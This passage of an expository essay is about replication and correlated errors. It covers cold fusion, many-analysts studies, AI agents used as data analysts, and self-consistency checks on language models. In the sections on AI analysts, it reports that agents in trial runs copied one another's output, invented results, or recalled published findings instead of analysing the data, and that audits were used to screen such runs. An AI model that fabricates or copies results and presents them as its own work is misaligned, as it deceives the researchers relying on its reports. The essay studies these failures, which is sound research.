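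The most thorough re-examination of cold fusion began in 2015. According to *‘Cold case’ of cold fusion reopened by Google-funded scientists* (Physics World, 2019), Google spent $10 million on a team of about 30 researchers. They tested 420 samples of nickel powder and found no excess heat. They also ran palladium experiments for weeks at a time, like earlier ones that had supposedly produced tritium, and saw no increase in tritium. *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (Berlinguette, Munday and colleagues, 2019) reported that the programme had yet to find any evidence of cold fusion.

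This is strong evidence against the nickel claim but weaker evidence against the original one. Proponents hold that fusion begins only when palladium contains about 0.875 deuterium atoms for each palladium atom, and the team exceeded that level only twice in several dozen tests. Berlinguette and colleagues concluded that continued scepticism was justified but nobody could yet rule cold fusion out. In 2021 a US government energy research agency, quoted by Messinger and colleagues, said there was still no widely accepted experiment that works on demand. The agency later put about $10 million into eight projects that might produce one.

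### How unpublished failures create confirmations

A false result can collect confirmations even if laboratories share no method, expectation or contaminant. Suppose twenty laboratories look for an effect that doesn't exist, and each has a 20% chance of finding it by mistake, independently of the others. On average, four will find it:

20 × 0.2 = 4

If those four publish and the other sixteen decide that they have nothing to report, the literature will contain four confirmations and no failures. A reader who assumes that only four laboratories tried will calculate the chance that all four were mistaken as

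0.2⁴ = 0.0016

or one in 625. But the relevant chance is that at least four of the twenty would be mistaken:

P(at least 4) = 1 − (0.0115 + 0.0576 + 0.1369 + 0.2054) ≈ 0.59

The numbers in brackets are the probabilities of zero, one, two and three false positives. Four published confirmations are therefore more likely than not, even though the effect doesn't exist. The chance of at least one is about 99%.

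The laboratories' errors are independent in this example, so keeping the laboratories further apart would not help, but publishing the failures would. If the effect were real and each laboratory had an 80% chance of detecting it, about sixteen of the twenty should succeed, so a record of four successes and sixteen failures would show that something was wrong.

Selective reporting may have inflated the apparent support for N-rays. Wood wrote that many physicists had spent days or weeks trying to repeat the experiments without success, and nobody knows how many of them never published. Selective reporting cannot explain much of the early support for cold fusion, because the failures were public and numerous. Later reports may even have underrepresented positive results, since Messinger and colleagues cite McKubre's remark that researchers with strong positive results, and their backers, are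 reluctant to publish.

The same arithmetic applies inside a single laboratory. If a faulty measurement indicates excess heat in one electrode out of five, a team that tests twenty electrodes will probably find several that seem to work, and may conclude that cold fusion is real but unreliable. Either an unreliable effect or an instrument that gives false alarms could produce that 20% success rate. To tell them apart, the team has to run an equal number of cells that should not work, such as cells with ordinary water, and count how many also seem to produce excess heat. One early criticism of Fleischmann and Pons was that they lacked such controls.

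### Whether these cases are typical

These three cases are notorious failures, chosen because confirmation went wrong, so they cannot show how often laboratories confirm false results. Confirmation may usually work. Other physicists quickly and correctly confirmed X-rays, which were discovered only eight years before N-rays and also seemed astonishing. The evidence for X-rays included photographs of the bones in a hand, which observers could see without a sensitive eye.

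Attempts to confirm the false claims also did much to expose them. Rubens, Lummer and Kelvin found no N-rays, some chemists could not make polywater, and most laboratories that looked for cold fusion in 1989 reported finding none. In each case, anyone who counted the failures as well as the successes had reason to doubt the claim. Believers could discount the failures by blaming poor eyesight, poor technique or unsuitable palladium.

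But the famous cases are also biased in the other direction, because they include only errors that somebody found. If every laboratory had contaminated its water, there would have been no failed replications to arouse suspicion, and belief in polywater might have lasted much longer. The objection is a good reason not to distrust confirmation in general, but it gives little reason to trust a particular claim whose effect is barely detectable and whose supporters can explain away every failure.

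### What the decisive tests did differently

The laboratories that confirmed these results repeated the experiments as described and looked for the reported effect. They could find it whether or not the explanation was right, because an observer's hopes or a dirty tube could produce it. Wood removed the supposed cause of the spectrum, and the observer still saw the spectrum. When chemists cleaned their glassware to remove the suspected impurities, polywater disappeared. Neither result would be expected if the original claim were true.

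Wood's test also worked only because the observer did not know that Wood had removed the prism. If Wood had announced it, the observer would probably have seen the spectrum vanish, as Blondlot's theory required, and the test would have looked like another confirmation. Concealment mattered less for polywater, because a chemist's hopes do not affect whether a chemical analysis detects salt.

Cold fusion has had no equally decisive test. The absence of neutrons comes closest, because any familiar kind of fusion would produce them and an error in measuring heat would not. But supporters can propose an unfamiliar nuclear process that releases few neutrons. The physicist Norman Ramsey, who co-chaired the Department of Energy panel, insisted on a preamble to its report, which explains that people can dismiss any good experiment that finds nothing by saying it failed for unknown reasons. A decisive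 test would require supporters to specify in advance the conditions under which heat must appear. The threshold of 0.875 partly meets this requirement, although the Google team found that level very hard to reach.

N-rays were much easier to test, and Wood's letter describes how their supporters could have done it. They needed two identical-looking sealed screens, one containing wet paper, which was supposed to block the rays, and the other dry paper. For each of a dozen photographs, one person would choose a screen and record the choice, and another would expose the plate without knowing which screen was in place. If a coin toss decided each choice, someone guessing would identify all twelve screens correctly about once in 4,096 attempts. Wood thought a day would be enough to settle the matter, and Blondlot could have done the experiment with his own assistant.

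## Many teams analysing one dataset

In a many-analysts study, the organisers give several teams the same dataset and the same question, and each team decides for itself how to analyse the data. Any difference between the teams' answers must therefore come from the analysis. The laboratories that tried to confirm N-rays or cold fusion, by contrast, each took their own measurements. Researchers who replicate a study with new data usually keep the original analysis and collect a fresh sample to find out whether the first result was due to chance.

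### Four studies with human teams

Silberzahn and colleagues (2018), in *Many analysts, one data set*, asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. The teams' estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31, where 1 would mean equal odds for both groups. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect against dark-skinned players and nine found no significant effect. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data*, no team found a significant effect in the other direction. The teams therefore disagreed much more about the effect's size and the strength of the evidence than about the effect's direction.

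Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams brain scans of 108 people who had made decisions about risk. As *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* describes, the teams tested nine hypotheses, each about whether a particular brain region was significantly active. No two teams prepared the scans for analysis in the same way, and according to *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes*, this affected their conclusions.

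The disagreement was sharper in Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty*. Seventy-three teams used surveys from 31 countries to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as state pensions and health care. Every team that finished became a co-author whatever it found, so nobody needed a striking result, and the teams submitted their plans before running their analyses. They produced 1,253 estimates. About a quarter were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts; 17% were significantly positive, and the rest were not significantly different from zero. The teams drew 89 conclusions, because some drew separate ones for two measures of immigration. They rejected the hypothesis in 54, supported it in 23, and concluded in 12 that the data could not test it.

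In finance, Menkveld and colleagues (2024) had 164 teams test six hypotheses about how well a market works. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) puts the labour at about 27 person-years. Menkveld and colleagues called the spread between teams the nonstandard error, by analogy with the standard error, which measures how much an estimate would vary from one random sample to another. The two were about the same size. If they are equal and independent, the total uncertainty is √2 times the standard error, or about 40% larger than the standard error a single team reports.

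### How much expertise and choices explain

In the red-card study, neither the analysts' expertise, nor their prior beliefs, nor their peers' ratings of the analyses readily explained the spread in the teams' results. In the immigration study, the researchers' characteristics explained at most 1.2% of the variation in the estimates. Experience may matter more in some technical fields. A 2025 study of brain imaging with infrared light is titled *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*.

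Breznau and colleagues also catalogued 166 decisions the teams had made, such as which countries to include and which statistical model to use. Of these, 107 were common to at least three teams. The decisions they could identify explained only 2.6% of the variation in the teams' results, and 95.2% remained unexplained after they had accounted for everything they had measured.

This figure is easy to misread. Software given the same data and code almost always produces the same result, so the teams' decisions, including their mistakes, must account for practically all of the variation. But a decision can matter a great deal without having any effect on average. Suppose each team makes two decisions with two options each, and its estimate is +1 if it picks the first option both times or the second option both times, and −1 otherwise. The two decisions together determine the estimate, even though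 neither explains any of the variation by itself.

Breznau and colleagues tested pairs of decisions, but 71 teams with numerical results are too few to estimate many combinations at once. In their simulation of 2,304 analyses, 23 decisions explained only about 16% of the variation, although the decisions presumably determined every result. So the unexplained 95% of the variation in the teams' results mainly shows how hard it is to trace a result to particular choices when the choices interact and many are too small for anyone to record.

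### The objection that the question was vague

Auspurg and Brüderl (2021) reanalysed the red-card data in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?* and argued that the teams' results differed because the teams understood the question differently and therefore estimated different things. Once Auspurg and Brüderl had precisely defined the estimand (the quantity an analysis is supposed to estimate) and used theory to decide what to adjust for, the results varied only within a narrow range.

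Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that defenders get a red card in 1% of their matches and forwards in 0.5%, whatever their skin colour, and that 60% of dark-skinned players are defenders but only 40% of light-skinned players are. The rates are then:

- dark-skinned players: 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 0.5% = 0.8%
- light-skinned players: 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 0.5% = 0.7%

A team that compares these rates will report that dark-skinned players get more red cards, while a team that compares only players in the same position will report no difference. Both are correct, but the first team has answered "who gets more red cards?" and the second something closer to "do referees treat similar players differently?" The original question can be read either way. The 29 teams adjusted for 21 different combinations of factors.

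Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, raised a similar objection to the immigration study, arguing that it tested several hypotheses rather than one. The teams could choose among several measures of immigration and six measures of support for policies on issues ranging from jobs to housing. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, replied that they meant to imitate a common situation in social science, in which researchers have a given hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. The regression is also some evidence against Engzell's objection, because the choices of survey question and immigration measure were among the decisions that explained so little. But the regression missed so much else that it may also have missed part of the effect of these choices.

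Auspurg and Brüderl's result is good evidence that the vagueness of the research question caused much of the spread in the red-card study. But research questions in published papers are often equally vague, and a reader who sees only one team's answer cannot tell that another interpretation of the question would have changed it. Restricting the analysis does not always produce agreement either. *Reproducibility of findings in modern PET neuroimaging* describes a challenge in which teams analysed a simulated set of brain scans, with fewer choices than in a real study, and still got different results.

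### One dataset, many AI agents

With AI agents, researchers can repeat a many-analysts study thousands of times and hold as much of the question constant as they like. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, found that a model's results could change between runs even with the same prompt and settings.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran agents 4,946 times on three datasets: the red-card data, an experiment on whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and American election surveys. They specified the estimand in advance, so for the red cards every agent had to report the adjusted difference between dark- and light-skinned players in the probability of a red card. Agents still often disagreed about whether the data supported the hypothesis. On the election surveys, agents tested whether people who watch more television news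 hold policy views that better fit their declared ideology, and even the estimates that passed an audit ranged from negative to positive.

The objection about vague questions still applies, because naming an estimand does not define everything in it. Each agent had to decide how to measure the mismatch between people's ideology and their policy views, and how to combine surveys from different years. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented analysis of one of the 29 human teams and let them depart from it where they saw good reason, the estimates clustered around that team's own. The spread shrinks as the instructions become more specific, much as Auspurg and Brüderl would expect. But when agents closely follow one team's analysis, their agreement doesn't show whether that analysis was a good choice.

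Gao and Xiao repeated the finance study with 150 Claude agents. The agents tested six hypotheses on about seven billion rows of trades and price quotes from 2015 to 2024 for SPY, a fund that follows the S&P 500 share index. The experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours. Each agent worked in a sealed computing environment because, in trial runs without one, agents had found and copied one another's output.

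One hypothesis was that trading volume had not changed. Agents that measured volume in dollars found that it grew by 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6%. Both results can be right because the price of the fund's shares rose over the decade. The choice of measure accounted for 95% of the variation between agents, and agents that made the same choice got almost identical answers. For three of the six hypotheses, though, Gao and Xiao found that the most influential choice explained about a fifth of the variation or less.

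The agents used a narrower range of methods than people had. All 150 fitted a trend line to the data, and none tried an approach based on relative changes, which 58% of the human teams had used. Gao and Xiao acknowledge that their instructions, which asked for an average change per year, may have encouraged trend lines. They also cite Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), who found that GPT models mostly used a few kinds of analysis in 158 runs on a version of the same task.

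Using fewer methods did not bring the agents' answers close together, however. For four of the six hypotheses, the middle half of the agents' estimates spanned more than three times a typical agent's standard error. Among the human teams, the spread was about one standard error. The agents and the human teams had different data, and the two studies may not have measured spread in the same way. The comparison is therefore too rough to prove that agents disagree more than people do, but it doesn't support the idea that they disagree less.

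### What models and instructions change

Agents built on different models tended to use different methods. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 used autocorrelation measures, while every agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 used variance-ratio measures. This fits the earlier finding that changing the model does more than changing the prompt to make programs fail differently.

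Gao and Xiao then gave the same task to 35 agents built on OpenAI's Codex models. On questions with only one natural measure, the Codex and Claude agents agreed almost exactly. Both groups put the typical change in the quoted spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, at −6.2% a year. But 34 of the 35 Codex agents measured trading volume in shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents, and the dispersion of volume estimates was 1.7 percentage points among Codex agents, compared with 10.7 among Claude agents. Someone who had used only Codex agents would have seen almost complete agreement and might never have learned that volume in dollars went up.

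The agents also revised their work after reading two written reviews by other agents. Although 42% of them changed a measure, the spread barely changed. When they could then read the five highest-rated reports, many agents switched measures, often in opposite directions. On trading volume, 87% of those that had used dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao attribute this to imitation, since nothing in the analysis justified switching in both directions.

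Instructions can push agents' conclusions in a chosen direction. Bertran and colleagues gave each agent one of five sets of instructions. Depending on the dataset, the share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most forceful request for supporting evidence than under the sceptical instruction. Merely telling an agent that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made a modest difference. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports a larger effect of belief alone. Agents assigned opposing prior beliefs often drew opposite conclusions from the same data, in fields from political science to biology. The two results may differ because of how strongly the prompts were worded, so it would be unwise to assume that a hint in the prompt is harmless.

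### Screening out invalid analyses

Some of the agents' analyses were simply bad. In pilot runs, Bertran and colleagues found agents that invented their results and others that recalled the published findings instead of analysing the data. They therefore had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, audit every run. The auditor read the full record of the agent's work, including its code and output, checked that the reported numbers were real, and scored the analysis on 13 criteria. It passed 67% of the runs. (*ForkSCOPE* (2026) gives the figure as 86%, possibly from a later version of the study.)

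| Instruction to the agent | Runs the audit excluded |
|---|---|
| The hypothesis is probably false | 21% |
| Neutral | 23% |
| The hypothesis is probably true | 22% |
| Search for the strongest supporting analysis | 53% |
| The same, in more forceful terms | 57% |

The audit removed many of the analyses in which agents had searched for a favourable result, but those that passed still leaned towards the answer requested in the prompt. The auditor was the same model as one of the four analysts, and it excluded 18% of that model's runs, compared with 26% to 48% for the other three. That model may just have been the best analyst, but it may also have missed the same kinds of mistakes as an auditor that it made as an analyst.

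Auditing single runs also can't stop a user from starting many and reporting only a favourable one, since that run may be sound enough to pass any audit. Reporting selectively misleads readers in the same way as laboratories not publishing their failures.

Gao and Xiao's remedy is to list the possible analyses before anyone sees a result. In their system, one agent lists the choices that a published paper's authors could have made, a second grades each option, and a third runs combinations of the acceptable ones. For ten papers, the second agent rated 952 options valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. The grading itself involved analytic choices. When a model from another company repeated the whole exercise, its grades matched the first model's on 221 of the 334 options that both had graded. For one economics paper, the first model chose a significance test under which none of 180 analyses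 supported the published conclusion, while a second model chose a different test and found support in 38%. Screening is much better at catching invented numbers and broken code than at determining which of several defensible methods is best.

### Why the programs agreed and the analysts did not

People working separately made the same mistakes in the N-version experiments, whereas separate analysts in many-analysts studies get different answers where one might have expected a single answer. The two designs leave different choices open to participants, so these findings do not necessarily conflict.

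The launch interceptor specification determined the right output for every input, so any two correct programs had to agree. The programmers could choose only how to compute that output, and their shared failures came from overlapping mistakes. Teams analysing a question such as whether immigration reduces support for social policy can also choose what to measure, whom to include and what to adjust for, so two analyses can disagree even if neither contains a mistake.

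Gao and Xiao's agents split over whether to count dollars or shares, which the question left open, but all 150 fitted a trend line because their instructions or training led them to. Comparing their answers shows that the unit was a choice, but not that the trend line was one too.

A little algebra shows what else the comparison hides. Let each team's estimate be

estimate = true value + data error + shared choices + own choices

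where the last three terms are the amounts by which each thing shifts the result. Subtract one team's estimate from another's, and the first three terms cancel, because they are the same for both. Only the difference between the teams' own choices is left. Suppose that the true effect is zero, faulty data add 2, a method that everyone uses adds 1, and the teams' own choices add or subtract up to 0.5. The estimates will all lie between 2.5 and 3.5. They will look like a precise measurement of an effect of about 3, and a thousand more teams would make the figure look more certain still.

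The data error includes both sampling error and recording mistakes. A clearer question would help the teams agree but would not reduce either kind of error.

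## What agreement and disagreement show

Someone who trusts a rederived result is usually relying on an argument with three premises:

1. Separate workers produced the derivations.
2. Separate workers rarely reach the same wrong answer.
3. The derivations agree.

The conclusion is that the answer is probably right.

A researcher can usually check that the workers were separate, for instance by reading the agents' logs. But the 1986 experiment showed that people who work separately can still make the same mistakes. Separation also isn't always needed to avoid repeating a mistake. For example, a bookkeeper who adds up a column again the next day is unlikely to make the same slip twice, even though she is checking her own work.

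Stegenga and Menon similarly argue in *Robustness and Independent Evidence* that lines of scientific evidence can depend on different materials, assumptions or theories without being probabilistically independent, so these differences alone do not make their agreement convincing. The argument from agreement therefore depends on separate workers rarely reaching the same wrong answer.

### How much agreement should raise confidence

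Let m be the probability that two wrong answers match. If two right answers always match, Bayes' theorem gives

P(right | agree) = P(both right) / (P(both right) + P(both wrong) × m)

Suppose that each of two derivations is right with probability 0.7, that they are independent, and that there are ten equally likely wrong answers. Both are then right with probability 0.49 and wrong with probability 0.09, and m is 0.1:

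0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09 × 0.1) = 0.98

Now suppose that each is still right 70% of the time, but both are wrong 20% of the time, and two wrong answers match in 60% of cases. Exactly one derivation is wrong in another 20% of cases, which leaves 60% in which both are right:

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.83

These figures correspond to an error correlation of about 0.52, within the range researchers have measured between different language models. Most of the loss of confidence comes from wrong answers matching more often. If only m changed, confidence would fall from 0.98 to 0.90, but if only the rate of joint failure changed, it would fall to 0.97. With just two possible answers, any two wrong ones match, so confidence would be only 0.84 even if the derivations were independent.

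The calculation also assumes that the derivations are reasonably reliable. If each is right only 5% of the time and the ten possible wrong answers are equally likely, each wrong answer is more likely than the right one. Agreement between two independent derivations then lowers confidence in their answer from 5% to under 3%.

The value of a third derivation depends on how much more often it would agree with a right answer than with a wrong one. In the correlated example, the odds that two matching answers are right are 0.6 to 0.12, or 5 to 1. A third matching answer multiplies these odds by the ratio of the two chances in the table.

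| Third derivation | Chance it agrees if the first two are right | Chance it agrees if they share a wrong answer | Confidence once it agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the other two | 70% | 3% | 99% |
| Another run of the same model | 95% | 80% | 86% |
| A copy | 100% | 100% | 83% |

The 95% and 80% are invented. If a model repeated its right and wrong answers equally often, agreement between its runs would be no evidence that an answer was right, however many times it ran.

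### Disagreement as an error detector

When a question has one right answer, two different answers can't both be right, so disagreement proves that at least one derivation is wrong. This holds whether or not the derivations are independent, and however skilled the workers are. Agreement alone doesn't prove that the answer is right, because both derivations may contain the same mistake.

Disagreement doesn't show which derivation is wrong, and both may be. Comparing answers also misses errors that both derivations share. In the independent example, at least one derivation is wrong in 51% of cases, and the comparison exposes 98% of those cases. In the correlated example, at least one is wrong in 40% of cases, and the comparison exposes only 70% of them. The correlated pair agrees 72% of the time, compared with 50% for the independent pair, so it looks more reassuring.

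Back-to-back testing relies on disagreement between versions to find faults. According to Vouk and McAllister (1990) in *Software Reliability Through Fault-Avoidance and Fault-Tolerance*, when any output differs, testers look for faults in all the versions, even if only one disagrees with the rest, because the majority may be wrong. They correct the faults they find and repeat the process until the comparisons show no differences or the failure rate is low enough.

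Testers who compare the versions' outputs don't have to work out the right outputs in advance, so they can use far more inputs than they could check by hand. Comparison can also reveal problems that nobody was looking for. Vouk and McAllister mention three accounting programs that ran in parallel at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, and a discrepancy between them was the first sign that someone had broken into the computer.

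Let γ be the probability that all the outputs match even though at least one version has failed. The probability that a single test exposes a failure is then

P(detect) = (1 − γ) × P(at least one version fails)

Suppose two versions share a fault that makes both fail on one input in 200. If their wrong outputs never match, about 600 random tests give a 95% chance of exposing the fault. If the outputs match 90% of the time, it takes about 6,000 tests, and if they match 99.9% of the time, about 600,000. If they always match, no number of tests is enough. Vouk and McAllister therefore advise running other tests after back-to-back testing to target the remaining faults.

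*Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports 61 faults in twenty versions of a program, apparently the versions from the NASA experiment. Comparing versions in pairs could have eliminated about 90% of the faults. Seven faults were common to several versions, and comparing versions in groups of five could have detected four of them. Most of the seven were trivial, and ordinary testing would have caught them, but the two difficult ones came from ambiguities in the specification.

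Missing a fault that both versions share matters less when testers compare a program with its earlier version to check that a change hasn't broken anything, because the change did not cause that fault.

### When different answers are both right

Two answers that look different prove an error only if they are not equivalent. One derivation may give 1/√2 and another √2/2, which are the same number. A program that compares answers must first convert them to a standard form, and mistakes in the conversion create false disagreements. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, reports that one language model seemed to give twenty different answers to questions with four options, until the analysis excluded responses that matched none of the options.

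Two answers can also differ because the question was vague. For example, some agents measured trading volume in dollars and others measured it in shares. This kind of disagreement reveals a fault in the question rather than in the derivations.

Numerical answers usually differ slightly because of rounding, so the person comparing them has to set a tolerance. With a tolerance of 1%, a derivation that is wrong by 0.8% will appear to agree with a correct one. Two answers can also agree with a third but not with each other. With a tolerance of 0.05, for example, 1.00 and 1.08 both agree with 1.04, but they differ from each other by 0.08. Whether three derivations agree may therefore depend on which pairs someone compares.

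### Whether varied evidence confirms more

Philosophers of science call a result robust if it stays the same across different ways of deriving or measuring it. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, explains why robustness is valuable by comparing one long derivation with several parallel ones. If each step has a 1% chance of error, a twenty-step derivation is sound with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. But if three independent derivations of this kind lead to the same result, the chance that all three are unsound is 0.18³, or about 0.6%. Wimsatt warns that results can have an "illusory robustness" if people wrongly presume that the derivations are independent.

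It seems natural that, other things being equal, more varied evidence should always confirm a hypothesis more strongly. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, showed that it doesn't. In their model, an instrument is perfectly reliable with probability r. Otherwise it is useless, and gives a positive result at random with probability a, whatever the truth. Two positive results from two instruments are better evidence than two from one instrument only if

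1 − 2(1 − a)(1 − r) > 0

For example, suppose that r and a are both 0.2 and that each instrument tests directly for a hypothesis with a 50% chance of being true. Positive results from two instruments raise confidence in the hypothesis to 84%, but two positive results from the same instrument raise it to 88%. A useless instrument would give two positive results in a row only 4% of the time, so the repetition is good evidence that the instrument works. If r is 0.6 instead, using two instruments raises confidence to 99%, compared with 97% for using the same one twice.

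A second positive result from the same instrument can even reduce confidence in a hypothesis. Suppose an instrument has a 50% chance of being reliable, and if it is unreliable, it gives a positive result 90% of the time whether or not the effect occurs. The hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true and predicts two separate effects, each with a 30% chance of occurring if it is true and 5% if it is false. After the first positive result, confidence in the hypothesis rises to 56%. After the second, it falls to 53%, because positive results for two unlikely effects suggest that the instrument is unreliable.

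Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected that unreliable sources are often biased instead of random. A biased source gives the same result every time, so consulting it again adds nothing. In the example where r and a are 0.2, one positive result from such a source puts confidence at 69%. A second positive result from the same source leaves it there, while one from a different source raises it to 84%. A language model with a fixed misconception is much more like this biased source than like a random one. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* makes a related criticism, that in Bovens and Hartmann's model a long run of consistent results from one instrument never looks too good to be true.

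The general rule fails even with Claveau's change. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier kept the biased sources but also considered tests of different consequences of a hypothesis. They found cases where more varied evidence confirms less even though the sources are probably reliable, and concluded that the thesis is at best a rule of thumb.

Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, argues that we should look for tests that rule out rival explanations, rather than for independent tests. His main example is Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains move in water and wondered whether the cause was peculiar to that plant. He saw the same motion in pollen from other plants, and later in powdered minerals, which ruled out a life force as the cause. These experiments were far from independent,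 since they differed in little except the particles. They were useful because each one ruled out a rival explanation that the earlier ones had left open. In Schupbach's account, a new method adds useful variety if the favoured explanation predicts that it will give the same result and a remaining rival predicts that it won't.

Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts this account for experiments like Brown's but doubts that it covers most cases of agreement between scientific models. Suppose that several models of an epidemic all predict that a measure will end it. The measure's success would explain these predictions only if the models were also adequate. Harris argues that the account fails when the models make incompatible assumptions about the same system. Landes (2020), in *Variety of evidence and the elimination of hypotheses*, criticises Horwich's earlier version of the eliminative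 approach and constructs cases in which less diverse evidence confirms more strongly.

For rederivation, Schupbach's account is still the most practical of these because it focuses on the other possible reasons for agreement. If a second run of the same model gives the same answer, a random slip is an unlikely explanation, but a misconception built into the model is as likely as before. If a different model gives the same answer, a peculiarity of the first model is a less likely explanation, but the agreement does nothing to rule out an error in their shared data.

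### Agreement as a measure of a model's confidence

Developers often use agreement to decide whether to trust a language model. In a method called self-consistency, a program sends the model the same question several times and returns the most common answer. The share of responses that give this answer serves as a measure of confidence.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested this measure on 265,000 responses from three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computing course collected the responses, each drawing 50 per question. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has difficult four-option science questions, and from the AIME mathematics competition, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Agreement correlated positively with correctness in all twelve comparisons, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59.

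Agreement was least informative for GPT-4.1, the most advanced of the three. In 77% of GPQA cases, at least 80% of its responses gave the same answer, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. When asked to reason step by step, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini was wrong in 28% of the cases where its responses agreed this much. The participants had not recorded the exact model versions, so Ding repeated part of the test on 48 questions with known versions. GPT-4.1 again agreed with itself more than GPT-4.1-mini did, but was no more accurate.

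Some of this agreement had little to do with science, because a model that favours certain option positions will agree with itself for a reason unrelated to the correct answer. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and its most common answer kept the same content on only 35% of them. The fall in accuracy is uncertain with so few questions. Both models also chose option D too rarely, whatever it contained.

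Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers match, which is m in the calculation above. If a model gives n wrong answers to a question, and nₐ of them are a particular answer a, the chance that two of the wrong answers match is

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

For example, if five of eight responses are wrong, and three give 12 while two give 15, C is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (5 × 4), or 0.4. Althoubi compared two sizes of the Qwen3 model with reasoning on and off, so that training could not explain any difference. Across five sets of questions, C ranged from 0.10 to 0.77. It was generally lowest on competition mathematics and highest on multiple-choice questions.

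Turning reasoning on raised C in all ten comparisons. With the larger model, for instance, C rose from 0.30 to 0.49 on a set of 500 mathematics problems and from 0.61 to 0.74 on GPQA. But the share of problems on which a model got fewer than half of its responses right fell from 37% to 14% on average. With reasoning on, a model therefore makes fewer errors, but asking it again is less likely to reveal them.

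Some errors produce no disagreement. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that a model repeats, in the same or equivalent words, in all fifteen further samples. Althoubi reports that the study tested a detector that looks for variation in meaning between answers. It scored 0.88 on other errors but 0.46 on self-consistent ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found such errors in a small sample of trivia questions. All three further responses supported the wrong answer for four of a DeepSeek model's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet's eight.

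In the trivia study, agreement was also the weakest of the signals tested. It scored 0.77 for DeepSeek and 0.79 for Sonnet on the same scale, while the models' stated confidence scored 0.92 and 0.96. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) found the opposite for an Apple model that runs on users' devices. Agreement among five responses identified errors better than any signal from a single response, on both trivia and school mathematics. The Apple model's stated confidence averaged about 99%, so it was little help in identifying errors. Agreement may be most useful when a model's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether its answers are right.

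Agreement can also save computation, even when it isn't reliable enough to establish an answer. Ding simulated a rule that stops collecting responses once a consensus forms. The rule used 60% fewer responses than a vote among all 50 and had the same error rate.

Agreement between models from different companies was not a reliable sign of correctness either. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 50% to 71% of cases. Their general preferences for certain options would have produced matches in 27% to 38% of cases. Each pair had only 12 to 15 such questions, and for the most advanced Claude model the excess could be due to chance. All four models were wrong on six questions. On one of these, they all chose D although the answer key gave B, so the key may be wrong.

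*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett, 2026) uses a second model to look for disagreement. The second model reads the first model's answer without writing its own, and the program measures how low a probability the second model assigns to each word. The method needs no answer key and aims to catch confident errors that the first model would repeat. Like back-to-back testing, it can miss a mistake that both models make.

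## Combining methods with different sources of bias

If two models make the same mistake, comparing their answers won't reveal it, but a different method might if it isn't affected by whatever misled the models. Researchers call this approach triangulation. Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, define it as answering one causal question with several approaches whose main sources of bias are different and probably unrelated. A bias is an error that pushes results in a particular direction, and a larger sample does not reduce it.

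Lawlor and colleagues set five conditions:

- There are at least two approaches, and preferably more, with unrelated main biases.
- They address the same causal question.
- The comparison allows for when, and for how long, each approach exposes people to the supposed cause.
- The researchers state the main biases of each approach.
- Where possible, they also state the direction of each bias, and ideally some of the biases have opposite directions.

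Using methods with biases in opposite directions puts both an upper and a lower limit on the true value. Suppose one method can only exaggerate an effect and another can only understate it. If they give estimates of 10 and 6 respectively, the true value lies between the two, apart from sampling error. If both methods can only exaggerate, the same estimates show that the true value is at most 6 but give no lower limit.

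Breastfeeding research provides a real example. In Britain, children who were breastfed for longer tend to have a lower body mass index, but better-off mothers are also more likely to breastfeed. In the poorer countries that Lawlor and colleagues used for comparison, better-off mothers were no more likely to breastfeed, or were less likely to, and longer breastfeeding was not linked to a lower body mass index. Wealth therefore probably explains much of the British result. As a further check, Lawlor and colleagues looked at whether pigeons had invaded the children's homes, which breastfeeding could not affect. Breastfeeding was associated with a lower chance of pigeon invasion as strongly as it was with a lower chance of obesity.

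### Why repeating a study is not enough

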